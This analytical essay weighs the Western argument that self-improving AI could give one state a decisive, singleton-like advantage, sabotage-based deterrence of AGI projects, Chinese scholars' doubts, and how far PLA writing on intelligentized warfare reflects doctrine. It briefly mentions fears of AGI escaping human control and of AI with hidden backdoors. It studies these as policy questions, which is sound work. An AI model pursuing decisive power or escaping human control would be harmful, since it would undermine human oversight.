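The Western argument begins with AI that does AI research. Bostrom describes the speed of progress as the effort put into improving a system, divided by the difficulty of improving it. People supply all the effort at first, but a capable AI can add its own, and each improvement lets it add more.

Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as productive as before. If each generation needs 1.2 times as much work as the last, the next one takes 9.6 months and the one after that takes 7.7. If each needs twice as much work, they take 16 and 21 months, so progress slows down even though the AI keeps getting better.

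Experts disagree about which pattern is more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI could well produce a century of technological progress in a decade. It also cites sceptics who reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

If progress does speed up, a small lead can become a large one. Suppose the leading country is seven months ahead when its AI becomes able to do a year's research in a month. When its rival reaches the same point seven months later, the leader will have made seven more years' worth of progress. Bostrom therefore thought the outcome depended on the speed of the transition to superintelligence. If the transition took days or weeks, one project would probably complete it before any other began it, but if it took decades,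 several could advance together.

In the last step of the argument, the leading state turns its inventions into military power before anyone can respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), comparing a lead of a few years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote his warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in *Against racing to AGI*, but they dispute that the winner of such a race would dominate the world.

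PLA officers might find Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War persuasive, since that war also taught them to fear falling a generation behind. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and it let the coalition spend months assembling its forces nearby. To dominate China or Russia, a state with superintelligence would also have to neutralize their nuclear missiles. Rendall and his co-authors report that some analysts think AI might do this by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by perfecting missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

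The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 shows that a state can have a powerful weapon that its main rival lacks for four years without dominating that rival. The Soviet Union still consolidated its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and its spies helped to end the monopoly. The United States had few bombs at first and chose not to use them to prevent a Soviet bomb. A superintelligence might give its owner more options than nuclear weapons gave the United States, including ways to disable an enemy's weapons without killing many people.

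Bostrom called one possible result of a decisive advantage a "singleton", a single authority that makes the highest decisions for the whole world. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) explained the idea to a military audience. He thought a singleton might end war, but that a state with one might first have to fight the states still trying to build their own.

### Two different singularities

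Chen Hanghui's battlefield singularity and the technological singularity in Bostrom's argument both involve machines that outpace people. Chen was writing about the speed of combat, where a commander may have seconds to react and may be unable to keep up with his own weapons. Bostrom's argument is about how fast research advances, and a state that is falling behind another may have months to react.

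Chen's singularity and superintelligence could each happen without the other. Chen's singularity needs only fast, ordinary software, so it could arrive even if neither army had invented anything new for years. Conversely, a superintelligence could spend a year designing quieter submarines, which naval officers could then command at the usual pace.

The two dangers also require different preparations. An army can prepare for very fast combat by writing rules for its machines in advance, but those rules won't protect it from a weapon it has never imagined. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's 2025 warning about a surprise strike by an adversary with AGI is the closest PLA authors have come to Bostrom's concern.

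Chinese companies discuss self-improving AI more often. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Z.ai, who imagines giving an artificial brain "hands and feet" so that it can act on the world and learn from the results. If AI has to learn this way, the speed of robots and physical experiments will limit its progress. An AI that can improve itself just by writing and testing code could advance much faster, so Zhang's route to AGI is less likely to produce a sudden, decisive lead.

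### Winning the race or sabotaging it

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended above all that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence threadbare. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the proposal had so far had little influence on American military and industrial policy, which still aimed at a general technological lead over China.

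*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that the case for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would let the United States dominate China, then China has strong reason to stop the American project, by force if necessary. If not, the United States has much less reason to accept the dangers of racing.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, tried to turn this problem into a source of stability by proposing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. No power would make a bid for superintelligence because each would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, explains that the sabotage could range from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on them and their power supply. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*,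 Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued that states would be likely to make such threats anyway, and that the right measures could make the threats stabilizing.

A hypothetical calculation shows how this deterrence depends on how likely China thinks American domination is. Suppose China would lose 100 points if the United States came to dominate it. Suppose also that sabotage works 80 per cent of the time and that China would lose 20 points from the retaliation. If China sees a 40 per cent chance that the American project will lead to domination, its expected loss is 40 points if it waits and 28 if it sabotages the project (20 from retaliation and 8 from the chance that sabotage fails). If China sees only a 10 per cent chance, its expected loss is 10 points if it waits and 22 if it sabotages. With these figures, sabotage is worthwhile only when China puts the chance above 25 per cent.

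Deterrence by sabotage therefore works only if Beijing believes AGI would give one state a decisive advantage, or if Washington thinks Beijing believes this. Many Chinese authors who discuss AGI do not believe it, so the threat of sabotage may be weaker than Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. American politicians who promise that the winner of the AGI race will dominate could make China more willing to attack.

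The threat also depends on noticing a rival's progress in time. The American think tank CNAS (2026) divides the contest into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. But it warns that these phases could be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. A state that can't tell whether its rival is six months or six years from AGI might attack too early, or not at all.

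### Chinese doubts that a lead would last

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wrote the most detailed Chinese case against treating AI like nuclear weapons. They don't mention Hendrycks or the commission, but their argument applies to both. They argue that people who make the comparison exaggerate what AI has in common with nuclear technology and wrongly treat China and the United States as if they were the two sides in the Cold War.

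Su and Jia doubt that being the first to master a leading technology is enough to give a state power. Following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they argue that the state also has to spread the technology through its economy. Electrification, for example, took about 50 years to raise productivity. They add that AI spreads more easily than nuclear technology because its developers rely on open exchange and its value comes from many uses.

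Su and Jia also distinguish two kinds of danger. Governments know what a nuclear weapon can do but may not know who has one, which is a problem of unequal information. With AI, no one, including regulators, can be sure beforehand what will go wrong, which Su and Jia call "common ignorance". Nuclear inspectors can monitor scarce materials such as uranium and plutonium, but algorithms and data are much harder to track.

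These differences weaken the case for deterrence by sabotage, because destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. They matter less for the most advanced models, because training them takes a lot of computing power and satellites can see large data centres. A more serious weakness is that Su and Jia never consider AI that speeds up its own development. Electricity could not improve its own technology, so its slow spread is an uncertain guide to how fast AI could change the balance of power.

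Chinese engineers doubt that general AI would give one state a decisive advantage for the simpler reason that they expect to catch up. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, quotes Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. Yao argued that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly reproduce it and sometimes improve on it, as they did with electric cars. Yang Qiang, who spoke at the same conference as Yao, pointed out that the internet began in the United States, but Chinese companies soon used it to build world-class products such as WeChat.

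Electric cars and the internet changed slowly enough for a follower to copy them and still have a useful product. In the example of a seven-month lead, the rival copies the first AGI, but by then the leader is seven years' worth of research ahead. Yao's examples are good evidence that Chinese companies can copy, but they do not establish whether copying would be fast enough.

The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, expects Chinese companies to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. He argues that unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States may lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

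### Infrastructure, pre-emption and joint control

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects five Chinese scholars' views. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published it in June 2026, a month after the Chinese and American leaders agreed to begin official talks on AI. The centre does research for China's foreign ministry and has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The essays are in English and probably reflect what Chinese experts want Americans to hear, which may not be everything they think.

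Lu Chuanying of Tongji University contrasts two routes to AGI. The United States has chosen a "model-centric" path, which concentrates money and computing power in a few companies to build the most capable model. China has chosen an "infrastructure" path, which spreads AI through industry and government and does not rely on a single technical approach. Lu admits that China's path has its own problems, including the effort coordination takes and uncertainty about when breakthroughs will come.

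If Lu is right, the two countries would partly be pursuing different goals. The first country to build AGI might be slow to use it, while a country that already had suitable data, networks and factories could use a copy at once. But if AGI let its owner reorganize an economy very quickly, or if the owner kept it secret, years of preparation for ordinary AI would matter less.

Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, objects to the American language of "winning the AI race". Xiao argues that if governments interpret every advance as a loss for the other side, cooperation on safety will become politically difficult just when it is most needed. A second concern is that governments may mistake technical failures for hostile acts, which would be a serious problem for deterrence by sabotage. If an American data centre burned down during a crisis, Washington would have to decide whether the cause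 was a faulty cable or a Chinese attack, when it already expected such attacks.

Qi Haotian of Peking University worries more about pre-emption. He fears that AI-assisted reconnaissance could help the stronger side find the weaker side's nuclear forces, and that the chance to destroy them would be "both a possibility and a temptation". The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. This fear is compatible with doubts about a lasting lead, because an advantage that makes a disarming strike possible may need to last only as long as the strike.

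Qi places only part of the blame on the United States. He describes the rivalry as worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which states arm only to protect what they have, because both countries also hope new technology will change the balance in their favour. He says they could "win the race but lose security".

The scholars' proposals for joint control are modest. Qi wants a communication channel through which the two governments could establish whether a dangerous AI failure was real, whether it was spreading and whether someone had faked it, leaving blame until later. For the data centre fire, they might exchange the time of the failure, the systems affected and the evidence of tampering. Sun Chenghao, also at the Tsinghua centre, wants other nuclear powers to join the 2024 agreement that people should control nuclear weapons, but he thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command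 systems is unrealistic.

None of these proposals would limit the development of AGI itself. Some Chinese scholars do write about the dangers of superintelligence, but *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025), for example, reviews ways to make it safe, such as aligning it with human values. An agreement to prevent a decisive lead would be much harder to reach, because it would have to restrict the leading companies, most of which are American, and give each government a way to check that the other was complying.

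### Does Beijing want AGI?

The race argument depends on the assumption that China is trying to reach AGI first. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy. In his view, the Chinese Communist Party wants to make breakthroughs in general AI and spread AI through the economy, with each supporting the other. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, had taken the opposite view that summer. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he called the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance largely a fiction.

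Johnson's most convincing evidence is Song-Chun Zhu's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which works on agents with human cognitive abilities. It opened in 2020 with support from the city government and two national ministries. In 2023 the city government also promised to explore "new paths" to 通用人工智能 through robotics and brain-inspired systems. A government that only wanted more versatile office software would have little reason to pursue these research aims.

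Other parts of Johnson's case depend heavily on translating 通用人工智能 as AGI. He counts as evidence a competition in Inner Mongolia that attracted more than 120 companies, though most of them probably entered products based on existing models. He also treats the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 as confirmation that the Party's leaders are pursuing AGI, but Chan points out that the plan doesn't directly mention AGI. He even cites a speech by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as a sign of what the Party-state believes.

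Chan thinks that the few official Chinese texts that use the term 通用人工智能 usually mean general-purpose AI. He cites a 2023 *People's Daily* article that contrasts it with systems built for a single task. But the same passage says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can generalize as people do, which supports Johnson's reading. The article's example is a system that combines text, images and speech to solve new problems. Commercial models can already do much of this, so the passage fits either reading.

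Lu writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, but three months earlier the Five-Year Plan had promised to explore paths to 通用人工智能. Lu's statement is consistent with the plan only if Lu reads the Chinese term in its weaker sense or does not count a single phrase as a strategy.

Because the words are so ambiguous, Chan proposes looking at what Beijing does. He argues that a government racing to AGI would import as many advanced American chips as possible, take control of its companies' data centres and stop those companies from giving away their best models. In February 2026 China was instead limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its own chip industry, leaving companies such as Alibaba and Tencent in charge of their computing power, and promoting open models.

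These are good tests for a short race. But if Beijing expected AGI to take 15 years, protecting its chip industry would be a sensible way to pursue it. Chinese companies could also reach AGI without a state programme. Wu has described a path through AGI to self-improving superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as his company's goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a similar distinction between the US government and US companies in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. If a Chinese company did build AGI, the Party could take control of it, regardless of its earlier plans.

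Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that Beijing is not racing has therefore held up better than Johnson's claim that AGI is central to its strategy. But it offers limited reassurance, because Rendall and his co-authors conclude only that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

China's treatment of open models is the part of Chan's test that may be changing. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, leaders of Chinese AI companies said the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. However, Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of advanced models.

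Such limits would let Beijing hold back a strategically important model, which it would need to do if it came to believe that general AI would give one state a decisive advantage. But Beijing could also want them to prevent misuse, protect Chinese companies' trade secrets or gain leverage in talks with Washington.

In his speech to the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping again emphasized open source and AI as a public good, so official policy had not yet turned away from open models. The evidence of a race would be clearer if the state stopped a company from releasing its best model and also gathered computing power for the next one.

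### Faster research and broken codes

The Western argument depends most on its first step, in which AI speeds up AI research. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building new AI systems. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

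Even doubling the pace of AI research could widen a lead considerably. Suppose a Chinese company starts seven months behind an American rival and keeps improving at the old pace while the rival improves twice as fast. After a year, the American company has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the Chinese company 12, so the gap has grown from seven months to 19. But Chinese companies also have models that can write code and run experiments. If their research doubles in speed too, they will soon match each American model in half the time it takes them now.

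Coding agents make the beginning of Bostrom's argument more credible, but they do not show that each gain will produce a larger one. Researchers also have to choose what to study and wait for experiments, and faster coding does little to speed up either. The survey records what experts expected in 2023, which is weaker evidence than measuring how much research has sped up.

A lead in research could have military value before it produced any new weapons. If an AI found weaknesses in a rival's ciphers, for example, its owner could exploit those weaknesses without building a factory. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already compromised its systems in a cyberattack.

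A decisive advantage might begin with a superintelligence making many such discoveries in a few months, because a rival might not learn of them until its communications and weapons had already failed.

Finding a weakness in a cipher does not by itself bring military dominance. Attackers may not be able to exploit it in practice, and many Chinese government systems use China's own encryption standards, which may not have the same weakness. The advantage can also disappear quickly. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Allied codebreakers could not read most of those submarines' messages for about ten months.

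Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A rival may also make the same discovery independently. If a Chinese model could find the same weaknesses several months later, the United States would have only those months to exploit them, and would have to spend part of that time repairing its own systems.

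## How far speculative writing represents Chinese doctrine

A military doctrine is the set of principles an army officially adopts and trains its units to follow. Most Chinese predictions about AI and war come from signed articles, which represent only their authors' views. The PLA keeps much of its doctrine secret, so outsiders must rely on public texts that differ greatly in authority.

### Kinds of text and their authority

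The table lists kinds of text from most to least authoritative. The order is approximate, because a signed article by a senior general may count for more than an anonymous commentary.

| Kind of text | What it can show | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Party congress reports and Xi Jinping's speeches | The leadership's goals, in a few general words | Xi's 2022 call for "unmanned intelligent combat forces" |
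| Military strategic guidelines | The kind of war the PLA must prepare for | None public in recent years |
| Defence white papers | The government's public position, partly for foreign readers | The 2019 white paper on "intelligent warfare" |
| Textbooks from the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University | What senior officers learn | The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* |
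| Official commentaries | The army's public line on a current event | A PLA social media account's attack in 2025 on Google's looser rules for military AI |
| Signed Military Forum articles | What officers may argue in print | Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on AGI |
| Academic and technical journals | What researchers are working on | Studies of how drone swarms share out targets |
| Blogs and reposts | One author's opinion, or what interests readers | A reposted lecture by Hu Xiaofeng on Deep Green |

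The texts with the most authority usually contain the least detail. Xi can commit the whole PLA with one sentence that doesn't explain how a swarm should attack, while an officer writing for the Military Forum can explain this at length without committing anyone. Foreign readers who want detail therefore rely on texts near the bottom of the table, and can easily assume they have as much authority as those near the top.

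### What the official texts contain

The Party's highest texts support the general idea of intelligentization. In his report to the 2017 Party congress, Xi called for faster development of military intelligentization (军事智能化). Takagi's count of no mentions in 2017 and three in 2022 therefore makes the official change look more sudden than it was. In 2022 Xi also told the PLA to study the features and laws of informatized and intelligentized warfare. He would have had less reason to give that order if he thought the PLA already had a settled theory of such warfare.

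In the 2019 defence white paper, the government described war as "evolving in form towards informationized warfare, and intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese for the last part, 智能化战争初现端倪, is closer to "the first signs of intelligentized warfare are appearing". The government listed AI with other technologies, including quantum information, big data and cloud computing. It did not define intelligent warfare, say when it would arrive or discuss which decisions machines might take. It admitted a more basic problem, that the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization".

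*The Science of Military Strategy*, from China's National Defense University, is a core text for senior colonels and higher officers. Joel Wuthnow of the U.S. National Defense University compared its 2020 and 2017 editions in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. In a new section, the 2020 edition notes a "rapid development of military intelligentization" and states that the "intelligentized features of informationized local wars are becoming steadily more apparent". It also makes intelligentization a requirement in most of the chapters on the individual services. The navy, for example, now needs "intelligentized equipment".

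This wording does not settle the dispute about stages of warfare. The textbook's postscript describes a shift in the form of war from informatization to intelligentization, which fits the view that a new stage is coming. The chapter on war planning, however, treats intelligentization as a feature of informatized wars, much as Jia Zifang and Wang Dong do. The passages that Wuthnow quotes assign no role to AGI and do not specify a point at which commanders leave the loop. The new edition also adds a section on wartime political work, with aims such as "unifying the thinking of war participants", so it gives more space to political control over people as well as to intelligent machines.

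The textbook also partly reveals the military strategic guidelines, which serve as China's military strategy. Wuthnow thinks its authors probably had access to them or to other non-public material. According to the textbook, the basic form of operations has changed from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations". The new term means closer coordination across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and the cognitive domain. AI could help with this, but the change doesn't require machines to replace commanders.

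Wuthnow describes such books as doctrinal teaching materials, not doctrine itself, and he found no fundamental rethinking of strategy in the 2020 edition. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls the same edition a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. Wuthnow's reading fits the quoted sentences better, since they describe informatized wars with some intelligentized features. Mayer also writes that the PLA treats AGI as an extension of intelligentization and not as an ethical dilemma, but the source is a 2024 journal article, not the textbook. Rong and Hu are an exception, since they worry at length about whether people could control AGI.

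### One article behind a well-known term

Kania's 2017 report made the term "battlefield singularity" well known in English. She writes in the summary that "certain PLA thinkers" expect a singularity on the battlefield, citing note 16, and explains the idea later in the report, citing notes 91, 92 and 93. All four notes refer to the same March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui, who is therefore the only thinker these notes identify.

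Kania was careful not to overstate agreement within the PLA. In one footnote she writes that the PLA did not appear to have a formal strategy for AI, and that technical officers and commanders probably held different views. In another, which draws partly on her conversations with PLA academics, she finds no "coherent, consensus set of ideas or theories" on AI in warfare. But she put these caveats in footnotes and used "singularity" in the title, so the term spread more widely than the caveats did.

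The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reposted Kania's summary under the same title. *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf* (2021), a reading list of her work, has "Approaching Battlefield Singularity" in its subtitle, which a casual reader could take for a description of current events. Scharre later adopted the term. None of these uses adds a second Chinese author who predicts a singularity. Wuthnow made better use of Kania's report, citing it as a primer on intelligentization, its main subject.

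The reasoning behind the term "battlefield singularity" has wider support than the term itself. Kania cites a July 2016 article by Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya in *China Military Science*, the Academy of Military Science's journal, for her broader point that the need for speed could make armies rely more on AI for decisions. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were discussing people "in" and "on" the loop as early as 2010, and in 2016 the university included the distinction in a patent for letting one operator control several drones.

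### What PLA researchers write about

Reading many texts gives a better idea of the PLA's interests than following one article. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. The pieces came from 16 academic journals, *PLA Daily* and state television.

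They found that most of the research was about the "kill chain" (杀伤链), the steps from finding a target to striking it. Researchers were working on ways to recognize radar jamming, track ships, plan routes for swarms, and work out whether an approaching drone was scouting, attacking or acting as a decoy. The researchers wrote much less about logistics, while state media covered AI in warehouses and supply in more depth than AI in weapons.

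Speed was a common theme. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District wrote in 2024 that intelligent systems could shorten the OODA loop and make "instant kills" possible. *PLA Daily* published one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains, by writers from combat brigades as well as universities. But Wang and colleagues looked for cases in which AI had sped up the loop or enabled many machines to fight together, and found only conceptual discussions in PLA publications. They did find reports of AI use in logistics from units in several regions.

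As a partial exception, engineers may bring about some of what Chen predicted without anyone in the PLA adopting his theory. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested swarm software on real drones, and that one operator could control more than 200 of them. If each of 200 drones needed a human decision every ten minutes, the operator would have three seconds for each, about as long as the officer facing eight missiles has in the air-defence example.

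Human responsibility remains a concern even at Chen's own college, the Nanjing Army Command College. Liu Kui, also at the college, argued in 2024 that AI models cannot take responsibility for what they do, so officers have to ask them the right questions, understand their limits and establish who is accountable.

The choice of journals affects these findings. Wang and colleagues started with some journals and added others as they searched. Several are general Chinese science journals in which PLA researchers publish. Most are technical, and authors in *Tactical Missile Technology*, for example, will write more about missile guidance than about the nature of war. For many articles the researchers could read only an abstract, and they had no reliable way to tell which articles mattered most to the PLA.

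This makes it hard to interpret their finding that PLA authors paid little attention to escalation or to AI that acts outside human control. Takagi, however, found extensive discussion of runaway weapons, unintended first strikes and escalation in *PLA Daily*'s theory articles of 2023. Interest may have declined after 2023, but the difference may also reflect who was writing, since an engineer writing about radar signals has little reason to discuss a nuclear crisis. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the PLA may confine sensitive topics to restricted journals or leave them to civilian specialists.

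### Spending as a test of belief

Spending can be better evidence of an army's beliefs than its newspaper, because money spent on one system can't be spent on another. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used more than 9,000 public PLA requests for bids on AI-related work from 2023 and 2024. They found the documents with keywords and a language model, had a language model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves with the Chinese originals available.

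The PLA requested software to combine data from many sensors, detect American ships and submarines, counter American satellites, and produce or recognize deepfakes. Many of the requests were for decision-support tools, some to help choose targets and others to search news and social media to predict unrest and political tension abroad. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

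These purchases fit the view of AI as an aid to commanders and an improvement to informatized warfare, but they are much weaker evidence against the bolder ideas. Probasco and colleagues largely left out robots and autonomous vehicles, on which an army that expected machines to do most of the fighting would spend much of its money. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and they could not see classified contracts. They give no references for individual documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check their reading.

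Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. An army can justify paying for an experiment without much faith in the idea behind it. For example, if a prototype costs 1 million yuan and would be worth 20 million if it worked, buying it makes sense when the chance of success is above 5 per cent. Re-equipping a force for 10 billion yuan, for a possible benefit of 20 billion, requires a chance above 50 per cent. The requests are therefore evidence of wide curiosity about AI, but they don't show how strongly the PLA's leaders believe in any particular theory.

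Reorganizing the armed forces is a larger commitment. In April 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force, which Xi described as a key pillar of the military's network information system. Wang and colleagues report that in June 2025 the PLA turned a college of the National University of Defense Technology into a separate, higher-ranking university under the new force, with courses in big data, intelligent vision and data links. This suggests that the leadership sees good networks as necessary for military AI, as Jia and Wang argued.

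### Does the PLA overrate AI?

Takagi found that 132 of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. The most common use he identified was military decision-making, with 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons, with 27. Another 14 discussed influencing people's thinking, and 10 discussed understanding the battlefield.

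Some of these articles support his worry that the PLA expects too much of AI. They predicted that AI would first improve commanders' decisions, then write whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions during combat. As evidence that AI might surpass most commanders, they pointed out that it had outscored more than 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam. The exam result is even weaker evidence than AlphaGo's victory, because AlphaGo faced an opponent who was trying to beat it.

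But Takagi also concluded that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limits. Other articles from the same year warned about biased training data, enemy deception and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Some authors argued that people would rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future because AI could approach human intelligence but not surpass it until the technological singularity arrived.

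Takagi reconciles the hopes and the warnings by treating the PLA's reforms as a bet. In his account, PLA thinkers know the limits of present AI, but they want to design the next form of war before the United States does. He compares them to the Germans who were developing new ideas about armoured warfare in the 1920s, while tanks were still primitive.

This explanation depends on the optimists and the doubters sharing one plan, but they may simply disagree. Takagi does not report how many of the 132 articles were mainly hopeful and how many were mainly cautious, so his count is good evidence that PLA authors write a lot about AI, but not that most of them overrate it.

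Wang and colleagues, who were not replying to Takagi, give a more sober account, writing that China's military analysts "do not view AI as a silver bullet" for making clear decisions in battle. PLA authors in their sample worried that AI systems would invent answers, contain hidden access points for enemy hackers, and create "information cocoons", in which commanders overlook whatever the software doesn't show them. These authors were mostly trying to make particular systems work, which tends to make people notice problems.

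Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, a short Indian commentary from January 2026, comes closer to Takagi's worry. It finds "inflated expectations" in the PLA and criticizes PLA authors for often treating AI as a shortcut to make up for a lack of combat experience. But it offers little evidence. The *PLA Daily* article it discusses doesn't show inflated expectations, since it recommends ChatGPT only for basic tasks such as data analysis and decision support.

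AI progress since 2023 has also weakened the charge of overestimation. Some of the optimists were right about the software, though they may still be wrong about war. When Takagi's articles appeared, a model that could turn a commander's guidance into a full operational plan was mostly a prediction. General-purpose models can now draft such a plan, but nobody outside the armed forces knows how well it would work in combat.

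### The opposite mistake

It would also be a mistake to dismiss all writing that lacks official approval, because a plan's absence from the press is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. War on the Rocks describes the Chinese military as opaque about its AI strategy and intentions, and any army is unlikely to announce publicly which weapons may fire without an officer's approval. If the PLA has detailed rules on this, they are probably classified. For instance, the Central Military Commission issued a new outline for joint operations in November 2020, but the text is not public.

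Debate can also come before doctrine. Pang Hongliang wrote of an "intelligentization military revolution" in *PLA Daily* in January 2016. Xi adopted the language of intelligentization at the Party congress 21 months later, and it appeared in the 2019 white paper. Anyone who ignored Pang because his idea was not yet official would have missed an early sign of a major policy. Similarly, in Germany, Heinz Guderian published a book on tank warfare in 1937, three years before he led a tank corps through the Ardennes.

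Such examples are easy to find in hindsight. At the rate Takagi counted, *PLA Daily* would have published about 4,000 theory articles since Pang's, and probably few of them changed official policy. An idea deserves more attention when authors from several institutions take it up, when it enters a textbook, and when units train or reorganize around it. All of this has happened with intelligentization, but there is no public sign that any of it has happened with the battlefield singularity in more than ten years.

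### Where each idea stands

In this table, "official" means the idea appears in a statement from the Party leadership or the government. "Widely argued" means many PLA authors support it, which does not make it policy.

| Idea | Standing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| War is becoming intelligentized | Official | Congress reports, the 2019 white paper and the 2026 Five-Year Plan |
| The PLA needs unmanned, intelligent forces | Official | Xi's 2022 report and the Five-Year Plan |
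| People must keep control of military AI | Official in general terms | The defence ministry's 2026 statement, which does not define control |
| Commanders must make the final decisions | Widely argued | Hundreds of *PLA Daily* articles |
| AI will greatly speed up the OODA loop | Widely argued | Articles by generals, combat units and researchers |
| Better algorithms will bring intelligence superiority | Widely argued | Many military authors, and a list of concepts from Xinhua |
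| Machines will do most of the fighting | Widely argued | Agreement that fewer people will fight, but not on how soon |
| AI improves informatized warfare without replacing it | Widely argued | PLA and civilian authors, and partly the 2020 textbook |
| AI will let the PLA overtake the US military | Widely argued | Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi and others, though many specialists doubt it |
| Combat will reach a battlefield singularity | Held by a few | Chen's article |
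| AGI would disrupt the concept of war | Held by a few | Rong and Hu's article |
| AGI could give one state a decisive advantage | Held by a few, at most | Rong and Hu's warning about a surprise strike, which stops short of this claim |

The PLA can pursue the official goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century without accepting the theory that AI offers a shortcut. Xi's support for unmanned forces also leaves open how much of the fighting they should do.

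Speculative writing about human control is the hardest to compare with doctrine, because a commander can make the final decision about an attack without approving each shot. The defence ministry's statement is consistent with requiring approval for every shot or only for the attack as a whole. The test with 200 drones suggests that PLA engineers are preparing for the second arrangement, at least for swarms, but a televised demonstration does not show what orders a unit would receive in war.
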